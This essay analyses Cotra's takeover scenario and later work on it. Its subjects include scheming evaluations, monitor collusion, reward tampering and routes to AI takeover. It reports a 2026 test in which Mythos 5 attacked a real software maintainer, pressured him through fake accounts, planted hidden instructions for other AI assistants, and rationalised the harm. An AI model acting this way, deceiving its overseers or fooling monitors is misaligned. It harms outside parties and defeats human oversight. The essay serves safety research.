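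Deception fell less in conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently and doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller. It also reports that rare but serious failures remained.

The experiment was not naive in Cotra's sense. OpenAI and Apollo designed it because they were worried about scheming, and they examined the models' reasoning as well as their behaviour. Earlier that year OpenAI had added two related risks to its safety framework, that models might undermine safeguards and that they might deliberately do badly on tests. But the training combined better instructions with training out bad behaviour, and it ran into the difficulty Cotra predicted for both. OpenAI points out that a model that has stopped scheming and a model that has learned to hide it look the same from the outside. Marius Hobbhahn,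 Apollo's chief executive, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that fixing specific behaviours could turn into a "cat-and-mouse game". He thought models might be improving at recognising tests faster than researchers were improving at testing.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team discovered a failure outside a planned safety experiment when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. The institute had been testing what attackers could do with AI agents. It runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*.

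Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worst. Its task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it targeted a real software project run by someone with no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later replayed the episode from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

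Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated, so the institute wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. When the record of an agent's task becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before the malicious submission, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

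After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Better instructions therefore helped a great deal, unlike better information, but they were not reliable. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 31 percent.

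The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish the task, but say their evidence is fairly indirect.

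The institute also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four did so in 1 percent or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, so the researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement was due to better alignment. UK AISI had given a similar warning in April, after testing whether models would sabotage safety research.

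It is hard to say whether the safety measures behind Mythos 5 were naive, because UK AISI didn't have the details of how Anthropic trained it. Anthropic had clearly gone beyond the basic safety measures of 2022, since it monitored its models and investigated their alignment. But the researchers think the alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, which would be a failure of everyday safety training despite Anthropic's other measures.

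The incident supports the weaker claim about such training better than it supports Cotra's story. Alex deceives people deliberately and passes every test. Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test, and its written reasoning suggests that it had often convinced itself that nobody would get hurt. Magma would have noticed this and trained it out. That process may have succeeded in the newer models, or they may have become better at recognising tests.

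Monitoring, which goes beyond Cotra's six measures, may not solve the problem on its own, because a bad argument that misleads a model could also mislead its monitor. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the July attack immediately. But Anthropic had found four other incidents in which its models reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Järviniemi and colleagues say that a monitor Anthropic uses to review transcripts would probably have missed the attack in one of the four incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions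 look justified.

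## What else the story assumes on the way to takeover

Even if a company races forward, succeeds with human feedback on diverse tasks and makes only a naive safety effort, its model might never attempt a takeover. Cotra's story also requires Alex to care about results beyond its current task and to have motives that favour seizing power. Alex must also need to control humanity, even though controlling a data centre might seem enough. Cotra argues for some of these steps and leaves others implicit, but none is among her three stipulated assumptions. She admitted that the story also simplifies how Alex is created, but thought this harmless.

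### The declared simplifications

Cotra said where the story departs from what she actually expected in 2022.

| In the story | What Cotra expected |
|---|---|
| Magma trains Alex from scratch in one run | Companies improve large models over many years, building on earlier ones |
| Alex trains in a lab, and then Magma deploys it | Models learn mostly by doing real work, with no clear line between using one and training the next |
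| Earlier AI has hardly sped up research or economic growth | Weaker models already automate parts of research |
| One general scientist model, whose copies specialise later | More division of labour between models |
| Alex arrives in the late 2020s and packs decades of innovation into months | Slower progress |

For most rows of the table, Cotra seems right that making the story more realistic would matter only if it changed one of her three assumptions. For example, instead of a single general model, the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed Comprehensive AI Services, in which many models each plan well only in a narrow field and general planning ability emerges from the whole collection. Cotra accepted that transformative AI might come about this way. But HFDT by definition trains one large model on many tasks, so in Drexler's scenario companies have not built AI by the method in her second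 assumption.

A longer timeline would help only if people used the extra years to go beyond basic safety measures, which would contradict the naive safety effort assumption. Cotra did write that the short timeline made the story much scarier than what she expected to happen, and it does leave developers less time to invent safer training methods or experiment on weaker models. But under the naive safety effort assumption, Magma wouldn't use those methods even if somebody had invented them.

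The story's clean split between lab and deployment makes it less alarming in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which Cotra considered plausible. She also thought it more likely that AI would automate research gradually, with Alex's predecessors already doing much of it, but she was not convinced that this would be much safer. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, she still expected gradual change, saying that weaker and narrower systems will probably have changed the world a good deal by the time AI outperforms the best human experts at everything they can do remotely.

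### Supervision by other models

A gradual path makes the one exception Cotra noted more likely to apply, because a company that finishes training something like Alex may already have models nearly as capable that could help supervise it. She doubted that this would be easy to turn into a strategy. She also worried that, because it requires very capable supervisors, there might be little time to try it before models became too capable to control.

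Magma has no other model nearly as capable as Alex, but companies in late 2026 are in a different position. Anthropic, for example, finished training three internal models between July and October. A company that trains models this often has one only slightly weaker than its newest. The gap could widen if AI research keeps accelerating, so a model like Alex isn't guaranteed to have near-equals, but it seems more likely than not to have them.

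Companies also already use models as supervisors. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review millions of transcripts for dangerous incidents. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in safety work as it improves. She said that checking everything the supervising models do slows the company down, but if people stop checking, they have given the models the power to take over.

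The exception to Cotra's claim is real, though it would disappear if all use of near-equal AI supervisors counted as a specific countermeasure, beyond a naive safety effort. Her own list of measures beyond the baseline does include having different kinds of models check one another. But a company may use an AI reviewer simply because it costs less than a human one. All three assumptions could then hold, more or less as she meant them, and the added realism might still prevent the takeover.

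How much it matters depends on whether the supervisors would do their job. One critic of the essay thought that a very basic scheme might stop a model that pursues whatever earned it reward in training. The company labels a set of bad actions and trains another copy of the same model to watch for them. If models pursue what earned them reward, this copy should be reliable, because it was rewarded for catching bad actions. The scheme works only for actions that people would recognise as bad if they saw them, and Alex might find an input that confuses the monitor. Still, most steps in a violent coup are easy to recognise as bad. The critic concluded that a takeover of this kind would probably also require some egregious failure of oversight.

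This is a strong reply to the version of the story in which Alex cares about reward. It is weaker if the models have other goals that a takeover would serve, since the monitor might share them. Even a monitor that cares only about reward might help a takeover. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had introduced Cotra to many of her arguments, pointed out in a comment that AI systems that won a takeover could go back and lower the rewards of models that hadn't helped. A monitor that expected this would have a reason not to report the other models.

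### How far ahead Alex looks

Shulman's threat works only on a model that cares about changes to its reward after its task is over. In the essay's main description, training maximises discounted reward up to the end of the current episode, so Alex has no obvious reason to care. The reader who expected a company in a hurry to produce a short-sighted model had this concern.

Alex could learn to plan and carry out long research projects without caring about the distant future. If Alex proposes a five-year research plan, an evaluator can reward it that afternoon for how promising the plan sounds. A model that cared only about that afternoon's reward could therefore become very good at five-year plans. The "HFDT scales far" assumption implies that Alex can plan a slow takeover, but not that it has any reason to give up something now for the sake of one.

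The essay mentions changing old rewards mainly as a way to punish bad behaviour that Magma discovers late, but in her reply to the reader in the comments, Cotra said she expected companies to routinely revise rewards for everything. Suppose Alex takes an action and receives a reward based on the evaluators' best guess. Later, Magma learns how things turned out and decides that the reward should have been higher or lower, so it replaces the old number and repeats the training update. Alex would then learn to take actions that people will approve of much later, even if episodes lasted only an hour.

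This gets around the discount factor γ, which otherwise makes distant rewards almost worthless. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps after an action counts for only

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

of its value. A revised reward takes the place of the original one, so it counts in full however late the revision comes. How far ahead Alex looks would then depend mostly on how long Magma goes on revising.

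Cotra thought companies would do this because it improves long-range planning. She also thought it needn't slow training, since a provisional reward is always available. She didn't discuss the difficulties. Magma would have to keep records of old episodes, work out which of many actions led to a result months later, and train its current model on choices that an older version made. The reader was mostly persuaded, and said caring about outcomes months away seemed fairly close to what a major danger would require.

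Revised rewards would also weaken a possible safety measure. *Reward button alignment* considers giving an AI system reward through a physical button on a wall and promising to press it in return for useful work. One commenter imagined keeping such a system short-sighted within each training episode, which could make it less likely to seize control of its rewards. Revision would interfere with this, as Shulman's comment explains, because a model that has finished a one-hour task still has something to gain or lose if somebody may change its score next year. If AI systems took over, they could raise every past score to the maximum.

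Cotra agreed that clever developers could find ways to set short-term incentives against long-term ones. Magma, which makes only a naive safety effort, would have no reason to look for them. So the three assumptions make a far-sighted Alex more likely but don't guarantee one. A company could satisfy all three and still decide that revising rewards was too much trouble.

### Whether Alex has to want reward

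Even a far-sighted Alex might not care about reward. A commenter, TurnTrout, asked why Cotra thought it plausible that training would produce a model that values reward for its own sake. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it, so if Alex earns reward by making a person smile, training strengthens the computations that led to the smile. Alex might come to care about smiles, or about something else, without caring about the number that Magma recorded.

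Cotra replied that her claim was about Alex's behaviour and that she was agnostic about what it would value. She said training would favour the strategy of working out how to get the most reward over a strategy such as always doing the nice thing. She described the first strategy, playing the training game, as a filter that many different kinds of mind could pass, and said we should ask which motives are likely among the models that do.

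TurnTrout doubted that designers would throw away an impressive model for missing a little reward, and asked what would do the filtering. Cotra answered that she meant gradient descent, which doesn't require anyone to reject a whole model.

TurnTrout also noted that neuroscientists know electrical stimulation of the brain can produce a great deal of reward, yet they don't stimulate their own brains this way. Since the brain very likely uses some form of reinforcement learning, the example shows that an intelligent learner can know how to get more reward and decline to do so. But these people never try the stimulation, so their brains never reinforce it. Cotra made the related point that if Alex exploited a security flaw in Magma's computers even once, as an experiment, the reward would strengthen whatever had led it to try. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a model that doesn't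 already want reward would ever try such an exploit.

Another reader thought Alex would have little reason to become directly interested in reward. Before Alex understands its situation, it has presumably learned habits that please people, and these should keep working afterwards. There would be little pressure to replace them unless Magma did something strange, such as announcing that it would now reward Alex for making people sad. Cotra disagreed. She thought that in nearly every complex task, a model could do slightly better by thinking about the reward and being not entirely honest. It might hide a small flaw in its work or tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. The reader found this fairly convincing, but still wondered whether calculation about reward would completely replace the older habits or just exist alongside them.

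Those habits could be valuable if they included an aversion to cheating. Cotra considers the argument that Alex might learn such an aversion early, as children do. Adults easily catch a child who steals, and most children grow up unwilling to steal even when they could get away with it. She is not persuaded, partly because Alex, unlike a child, has already learned to predict enormous amounts of text when reinforcement learning begins. That text includes papers on reinforcement learning, so Alex may understand reward from the start. She also doubts that an early aversion would survive if dishonesty kept earning substantially more reward.

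Another argument for optimism is that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so one would expect any ability, including the ability to deceive, to grow gradually. Magma might then catch Alex's first clumsy lies and train the habit out before Alex became good at lying. One commenter described how this could fail. Suppose Alex considers lying from time to time while it is still bad at it, correctly predicts that people would catch it, and stays honest. Its understanding of people keeps improving until it predicts that a lie would succeed, and only then does it lie. Magma would have had no clumsy lies to notice, even though Alex's ability to deceive grew gradually. The commenter acknowledged that this scenario assumes Alex is trying to get reward, which was the point in dispute.

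Cotra's answer to TurnTrout is enough for her account of the lab, which requires only that Alex behave as if it were maximising reward. But in deployment Alex meets opportunities it never had in training. A model that wants reward and a model that only has reward-getting habits could act identically in the lab and very differently once a coup is possible. To predict what Alex will do then, Cotra needs some view about its motives.

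### Motives other than reward

Cotra thought it would make little difference whether Alex wanted reward. If it didn't, she expected it to have a complicated set of alien motives. She compared Magma to a company trying to keep control of a technologically advanced alien species. Whatever the aliens wanted, they would probably get more of it if humans could not reshape or switch off their entire species.

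The exception would be an Alex that wanted to help people. Cotra thought such an Alex was possible, but that training would do little to favour it. A benevolent Alex that was always straightforward would earn less reward than more manipulative competitors, so to survive training it would have to play the training game like the rest, and its benevolence would make no visible difference in the lab. An early drive to be helpful might get a head start because it earned reward, but so might drives to understand the world or finish tasks quickly, and drives that make no sense to people.

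Cotra also considered an Alex that follows moral rules whatever its goals are, just as most people pursue their ambitions without killing for them. However, the copies of Alex would be under the nearly absolute control of a group with different values, and she thought ordinary people in that position might well revolt. Alex's morality might limit the collateral damage, but she thought Alex would leave humans in charge only if it had something more like Stockholm syndrome, in which hostages become attached to their captors.

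Whether almost any motive favours takeover depends on how much the motive leaves to gain. Suppose we measure how well a goal is satisfied on a scale from 0 to 1. Obedience achieves *c*, a successful takeover achieves *s*, and a failed one achieves *f*. If the chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worthwhile when

*p* > (*c* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, a model should attempt a takeover once its chance of success exceeds *c*. A model that wants to discover all the secrets of the universe might get only a tenth of what it wants under human control, so it should try once its chance exceeds 10 percent. For a model that mainly wants to do today's work well, *c* may already be 0.99, and it should wait for a chance better than 99 percent. Cotra could reply that Alex is patient and that its chances keep improving. Several million copies that advance technology faster than people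 can follow might well pass 99 percent eventually. But if the takeover itself makes success worth less to the second model, perhaps because it dislikes conflict, *s* may fall below *c*, and then no chance of success is high enough to justify an attempt.

One reader thought Cotra had assumed too much about the kind of goals Alex would have. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent maximises it by choosing whatever leads to the highest number. Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if we allow odd ones. For example, an assistant that answers a question and then stops maximises a function that assigns the highest number to giving that answer in exactly those circumstances. Such functions are mostly harmless. The conclusion that Alex would seize power follows only if its behaviour fits one of the simpler functions, which cover outcomes far beyond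 the task.

The reader could think of basically one way this could happen. Training would have to work roughly as if it first selected a simple goal that fitted the past rewards, and then looked for the best way to achieve it. The reader thought gradient descent was unlikely to work like this. They admitted that the case against the assumption was weak, but wanted Cotra to recognise how strong the assumption was.

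Cotra doesn't need all of this, because Alex could have a hundred motives, most of them harmless, and still be dangerous if one was ambitious and strong enough to govern its behaviour when an opportunity came. But she still has to assume that training would produce such a motive, which doesn't follow from Alex being intelligent.

The same reader gave rough odds for how a general AI trained by HFDT would behave, and said that a couple of hours' thought might change them substantially:

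- 30 percent that its behaviour is basically fine, or that any instability is easy to manage;
- 30 percent that it is unstable and hard to manage, with serious but not catastrophic results;
- 30 percent that it is unstable in ways that include catastrophic behaviour;
- 10 percent that its behaviour converges on something catastrophic.

The reader took Cotra to be giving the last possibility more than 50 percent, and thought this was far too high.

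These odds are less reassuring than they look. The reader considered catastrophe highly likely in the whole of the last 40 percent, because people would probably build such systems many times and see a range of behaviour. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, for instance, ten independent attempts would have a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If "highly likely" means about 90 percent, the reader's overall chance of catastrophe is 36 percent. Cotra puts the chance of takeover under her assumptions above 50 percent, so they disagree much more about the cause of the danger than about its size. She expected a capable model to settle on seizing power, while the reader mostly expected models to be unpredictable and thought that with enough attempts one of them would do something terrible.

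### Why Alex would not stop at the data centre

Another reader asked why Alex, even if it does want reward, would need to control humanity. Taking over the data centre where it runs, or Magma itself, looks much easier and carries less risk of discovery, and the reader saw no reason going further would raise Alex's reward.

Cotra had described even smaller ways Alex might cheat. It might edit the logs of its actions before evaluators see them, for instance to correct a wrong prediction after learning the outcome. It might produce text that looks like routine instructions telling contractors to click the approval button. Or it might bribe an employee with ideas good enough to earn them a promotion. She was unsure how often Alex would do such things in the lab, because people who found out would consider them a blatant violation and could punish Alex later.

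The gains from all of these would be hard to keep. Magma can't let Alex have the maximum reward all the time, because training improves a model only if better work gets more reward than worse work. Once its engineers noticed perfect scores, they would try to regain control, and they could call on the police and eventually the army. Cotra wrote in a comment that once a group of AI systems tries to escape human control, it is in effect at war with humanity, because people could physically destroy the data centres. *Reward button alignment* gives an example with the same incentive, in which the AI system would want to seize the button and then wipe out humanity as a preventive measure.

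What Alex would have to control also depends on what "reward" means to it. If it cares about the number in Magma's records, it would need to control the computers that store them. If it cares about particular people entering a high score, it could take those people hostage. If it cares about people believing that it is doing well, it could fake every report and log they see and keep them in an illusion like the one in the film *The Truman Show*. This last approach might require very little fighting, but Alex would have to control every source of information that could reveal the deception.

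The answer to the reader's question therefore depends heavily on how far ahead Alex looks. Suppose Alex seizes a data centre and people have a 1 percent chance of recapturing it in any given month. Alex can be almost certain of holding it for a day. Its chance of holding it for ten years is only

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

A short-sighted Alex could be satisfied with controlling the data centre, but a far-sighted one has a reason to remove the threat from anyone in the world who could bomb the building or build a rival. So the routine revision of rewards, which Cotra mentioned only in a comment, supports this part of the story as well.

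Removing the threat needn't mean killing everyone. Ben Pace, another commenter, argued that people might build a second powerful AI that endangered the first, which would therefore want to destroy their ability to compute. Cotra thought a very powerful system could prevent this just as easily without destroying people. Shulman suggested that it could watch every person with small police drones and put controls in all computer equipment, using a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources. People could then live in great wealth, but they would have permanently lost control.

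### What would count as evidence

Cotra doubted that observation could settle these questions about Alex's horizon and motives in time. Researchers had already collected many cases of models earning reward in unintended ways. People who fear a takeover cite these cases as warnings, while others note that the behaviour was mostly harmless and that developers easily corrected it. She expected the two sides to keep interpreting the same evidence in opposite ways for years.

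Since nobody can safely give a model a real chance to take over, developers could only stage a fake one, and the model might notice. Paul Christiano, who influenced Cotra's views on alignment more than anyone else, suggested that a model could wait for an event that will probably happen one day but is too hard to stage, such as somebody factoring an extremely large number. One reader doubted that even this would be conclusive, because a far more advanced civilisation might be running the test and might have factored the number long before.

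Cotra also didn't expect experiments on the models of 2022 to change her mind very much, because those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared the problem to that of technologically backward aliens who learn that a human spaceship will arrive in ten years and wonder whether the humans will conquer them. The aliens can experiment only on mice that an earlier ship left behind, and they would probably learn more by reasoning about the question than by studying the mice. She called the comparison deliberately extreme. Small language models can talk, and they resemble their successors more than mice resemble people.

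She did describe one kind of result that would move her a lot if researchers produced it many times in different areas:

1. Show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. It might reliably predict the colour of stop signs and strawberries.
2. Choose a form of reinforcement learning that ought to encourage the model to use this ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects.
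3. Predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects, because gradient descent finds that more natural.
4. Run the training and show that the prediction was right.

Cotra reasoned that Alex can play the training game and that training rewards it for doing so. Anyone who expects Alex to be honest anyway is claiming to know a specific way that gradient descent will fail to find the best strategy. If researchers can't predict such failures in simple cases, she saw little reason to trust their predictions about Alex.

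This demand is fair to someone confident that Alex would be honest. It is less fair to the reader who gave the four sets of odds and claims only that nobody can tell what training will produce. That reader doesn't need to make successful predictions about purple objects, and repeated failures to predict what gradient descent does would, if anything, support their view. Passing Cotra's test could therefore show that optimists understand training, but their failing it wouldn't show that she does.

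In the comments she suggested another test, in which researchers would train a model to pursue red things and then reward it for a while for pursuing blue things. If it kept pursuing red things, that would be evidence that some kinds of training produce motives that survive later incentives, making it more plausible that an early commitment to honesty could survive too. She didn't expect sceptics of her story to consider this test reasonable either.

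This part of the essay particularly troubled Shiroe, the commenter whose complaint of futility had prompted Cotra's 25 percent estimate. Machine learning relies on experimental results, but Shiroe thought AI safety was so dominated by theory that its own practitioners denied they could learn anything from experiments until it was too late. Shiroe wanted researchers to publish striking demonstrations, such as AI agents learning to deceive people hired online for the experiment.

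Cotra replied that she had meant only that it was hard to name a realistic experiment on existing models that would greatly reduce her worry about baseline HFDT and that her opponents would also accept as fair. She thought plenty of experiments could help reduce the risk, including demonstrations of deception like those Shiroe wanted. She expected most of the technical work needed to prevent a takeover to be experimental. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research, but made an exception for the Alignment Research Center, which she disclosed her husband had founded. Other readers disagreed strongly, and one said that five years of experimental alignment research had mostly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment outside the study of models' inner workings.

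Cotra's reason for doubting experiments is much weaker than it was in 2022, because models now often recognise when someone is testing them. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours has credited her with anticipating this. He also thought later research had broadly confirmed her warning that models trained not to misbehave may learn to hide their misbehaviour. But the ambiguity she predicted has appeared too. UK AISI, for example, couldn't tell how much of the apparent improvement in Anthropic's newer models was real and how much came from the models suspecting a test.

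Cotra told Shiroe that experimenters could make more progress by assuming the risk is real and trying to reduce it than by trying to settle whether it exists. That is a good answer to the charge of hopelessness but a weaker one for a sceptic, because an experiment can show that a safeguard works without showing that it was needed.

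## What the assumptions allowed the author to argue, and how later writers changed them

Cotra meant her assumptions to show what the risk looks like without countermeasures, "and hence what safety efforts should be looking to accomplish", before anyone discussed the countermeasures themselves. We need that comparison to judge whether a safeguard was needed. Magma is a bit like the patients in a medical trial who get only the usual care. The value of a countermeasure is the difference between Magma's risk and the risk of an otherwise identical company that adopts it.

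The comparison also shows that countermeasures must do more than make visible misbehaviour rarer. Magma's safety work already removes all the bad behaviour that people can see, but dishonesty still sometimes earns Alex more reward. At the end of the essay, Cotra asks researchers which training strategies her argument would not apply to, and whether they would be as practical as the easiest path. She also asks which tests should make us feel safer about a highly intelligent model that may be trying to game them.

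Cotra worked out what happens to Magma by argument, whereas doctors in a medical trial observe what happens to the patients who get the usual care. If she overstated Magma's risk, people who rely on her story will also overestimate how much countermeasures would help.

### What the assumptions keep out of the argument

Some people doubt that AI will take over because they think a model like Alex wouldn't try, and others because they think people would notice the danger and stop building such models. Cotra assumed racing and naive effort, "deliberately setting aside" the question of how people would react. A doubter then has to explain, in terms of machine learning, why Alex would behave well, and can't rely on a guess about what executives or governments would do.

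The assumptions allowed Cotra to make what she called a "narrow, but strong" claim. It was narrow because it covered only worlds in which her assumptions held, and strong because she expected a takeover in those worlds. Limiting the claim made it easier to defend, since she didn't have to argue against ways of avoiding takeover that her assumptions ruled out. She was not saying that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid, and she was not confident that even the narrow claim was right.

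Cotra's claim was well suited to her main opponents, researchers who were more confident than she was in her premise about training but saw much less danger in it. They could dispute only what follows from the premise, and they had the most reason to care whether she was right about that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a researcher gives Cotra's scenario a 60 percent chance and a takeover within it a 5 percent chance. The scenario then adds 3 percentage points to the researcher's overall estimate of the risk. If Cotra persuades the researcher to raise the 5 percent to 60, it adds 36 points. For someone who gives the scenario only a 1 percent chance, the same change would raise the added risk from 0.05 points to 0.6.

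Cotra also used the naive safety effort assumption to make Magma conscientious about everyday safety, so readers can't blame the takeover on recklessness and conclude that a responsible company would be fine. She concluded that a broad commitment to safety and ethics, without special attention to takeover, "seems to leave us with a substantial risk".

Such a company might be reassured to see its models become safer as they grow. Larger models trained on more varied data are usually better at applying what they have learned to new situations, so many everyday safety problems shrink with scale. For example, a model that has learned not to make some racist remarks will also avoid others that never came up in training. Cotra thought the risk of takeover would grow even as the company saw steady improvement on every problem it measured. A model that had learned to pursue reward would also apply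 that lesson to new situations, including one in which it could seize control of the reward.

This argument depends on what training teaches. If Alex had learned to be honest, better generalisation would make it honest in more situations. So the observation that larger models generalise better doesn't favour either side until we know what they have learned.

### Magma with time to prepare

Karnofsky began to relax Cotra's assumptions in his August 2022 post on how to align transformative AI if it arrives very soon. His Magma still uses HFDT and expects to develop transformative AI within a year. But it has between six months and two years to take special measures before anyone else is likely to deploy a similar system. Karnofsky calls this kind of exercise a nearcast, which means working out what to do if the crucial events happen soon, in a world much like today's.

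Karnofsky keeps the scaling assumption but drops the naive safety effort assumption, because his Magma fears a takeover and tries to prevent one. He only loosens the racing assumption. Magma can delay, but if it waits too long, a less careful developer may deploy a dangerous system first. Karnofsky calls this danger "inaction risk" and the danger of a takeover by Magma's own models "action risk."

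His Magma tries to balance the two by building AI that is safe enough to help. Such systems could find security holes before hostile ones do, speed up alignment research, or help governments detect violations of an agreement. Many of his safety measures develop ideas from Cotra's list, and he particularly emphasizes having different models check one another. This could fail if human judges can't tell which of two disagreeing models is lying. The models might also collude, with one giving up reward now by keeping quiet about another's deception because it expects powerful AI systems to reward it later.

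Karnofsky's Magma might also spend 100 times the usual effort examining a piece of AI-written code that has already passed as safe. If it finds deception, Karnofsky thinks it should conclude that its methods aren't working, look for fundamentally better ones and warn other developers, whereas Cotra's Magma simply penalises the model and carries on.

Karnofsky thought the outcome would depend heavily on facts that nobody knew yet. If models don't learn to play the training game, he thought the outlook was good almost regardless of what else Magma does. If they become far more capable than whatever supervises them, he doubted that any of his measures would be enough. He expected something in between, where a lot depends on whether models can serve as checks on one another. He considered takeover a serious risk but not inevitable, and had little sympathy for anyone who put its chance in his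 scenario below 10 percent or above 90.

That range is too wide to show how much Magma gains from its preparations, which is what a baseline is supposed to help measure. Cotra puts the risk without those preparations above 50 percent, and Karnofsky allows that it could exceed 50 percent even with them. Karnofsky also thought Magma might benefit a lot from continuing its safety work well past the point where wanting a useful product would justify it, which is about where Cotra's Magma stops.

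### How much would the preparation help?

Two readers wrote a long commentary on Karnofsky's post, with feedback from him. They wanted to relax the racing assumption further by having the leading companies agree to deploy whichever AI turned out to be best aligned, no matter who built it. In their example, one company starts with a 10 percent chance of producing a well-aligned system and its rival with a 4 percent chance. If the first company tests its system and its estimate of that chance falls below 4 percent, which happens more than half the time in the example, it should let the rival deploy its own.

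The commentators' main disagreement with Karnofsky was about punishing deception. He thought that even a slightly higher chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile, since Magma could make the penalties especially large. The commentators replied that large penalties work only if supervisors know how often they catch deception and very rarely punish honest work by mistake. For the penalties to work, the model may also have to care about reward.

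To see why mistakes matter, let *q* be the chance of catching a deceptive action, *d* the reward if nobody catches it, and *L* the penalty. Deception is then worth

(1 − *q*)*d* − *qL*

on average. If honest work earns *h* but supervisors wrongly punish it with probability *f*, it is worth

(1 − *f*)*h* − *fL*.

The commentators imagined supervisors who think they catch half of all deception but really catch 5 percent. If *d* is 3, *h* is 1 and the supervisors set a penalty of 2, they think deception is worth 0.5 and honesty 1, but deception is really worth 2.75. If they discover their error and raise the penalty to 40, the value of deception falls to 0.85 and honesty becomes the better choice, provided they never punish honest work. But if they wrongly punish just 3 percent of honest work, its value falls to −0.23, and the model would do better to deceive them or do nothing.

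The commentators are right that harsh penalties can't replace good supervision. Their objection is weaker for actions that supervisors would hardly ever mistake for honest work, such as forging a test result. For these actions, *f* is close to zero, so Karnofsky's strategy could work even if supervisors caught few cases.

The commentators also doubted that people could reliably judge debates between AI systems. One was sceptical of another of Karnofsky's ideas, rewarding a model for plans that people approve of instead of for results. This commentator argued that the model would still gain from plans that only look good, and that if people insist on reasoning they can check step by step, they may lose most of the model's ability. The commentator drew a comparison with chess, and thought that no way of combining a million players rated 1500 would produce a team that could beat one player rated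 2800.

The same commentator objected to a test meant to tempt a power-seeking model into revealing itself. Magma would place the model in a virtual world and promise to spend $10 million running it, whether or not the model took that world over. A model that behaved well to fool its testers would be giving up a guaranteed gain in the hope that some future AI would seize the real world and reward it. Karnofsky thought this would be an unattractive gamble. The commentator wasn't convinced, at least for very advanced AI, and thought Karnofsky should have supported the claim with an expected value calculation.

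Suppose the model expects a share of the real world worth $100 trillion if its gamble succeeds. That is ten million times the value of the $10 million bait, so a model that values resources in proportion to their amount should refuse the bait if the gamble has a better than one in ten million chance of succeeding. A model that cares much more about its first $10 million than about later millions, as most people do, might accept. The test could therefore miss the most ambitious models even if it catches those with modest ambitions.

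The commentators also estimated Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. One said 25 percent and the other 56 percent. This Magma has months to prepare and takes alignment seriously, so for the first commentator, dropping the naive safety effort assumption is nowhere near enough to make Magma safe. The second gave a 10 to 60 percent chance that AI would turn out to do what its developers intended without months of alignment work, a range wide enough that Cotra's claim could be either true or false.

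They then asked what would happen if half the talent working on AI risk disappeared. The pessimist thought this would remove about 3 percent of the remaining 25 percent chance of success, raising the risk by 0.75 percentage points. The other thought it would remove about 0.4 percent of a 56 percent chance, raising the risk by about 0.2 points. The pessimist reasoned that success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which people can't control. Losing half the field is different from having every company stop at basic measures, so these figures don't directly measure the value of Karnofsky's preparations. But if the pessimist is right, the gap between Karnofsky's Magma and Cotra's may be fairly small, because both are likely to fail.

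### A weaker claim: models that could learn to deceive

Other writers changed the premises without continuing Magma's story. In August 2022, a few weeks after Cotra's essay, Ngo (2022) restated the case for machine-learning researchers in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He borrowed Cotra's idea of walking through an illustrative training process. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may surpass people at a wide range of important tasks. He argued that such systems "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human perspective unless people take substantial action to prevent it.

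"Substantial action" is a looser condition than naive safety effort. Cotra specifies the measures Magma takes, so a reader can ask whether a real company has gone beyond them, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a company's safety programme is substantial.

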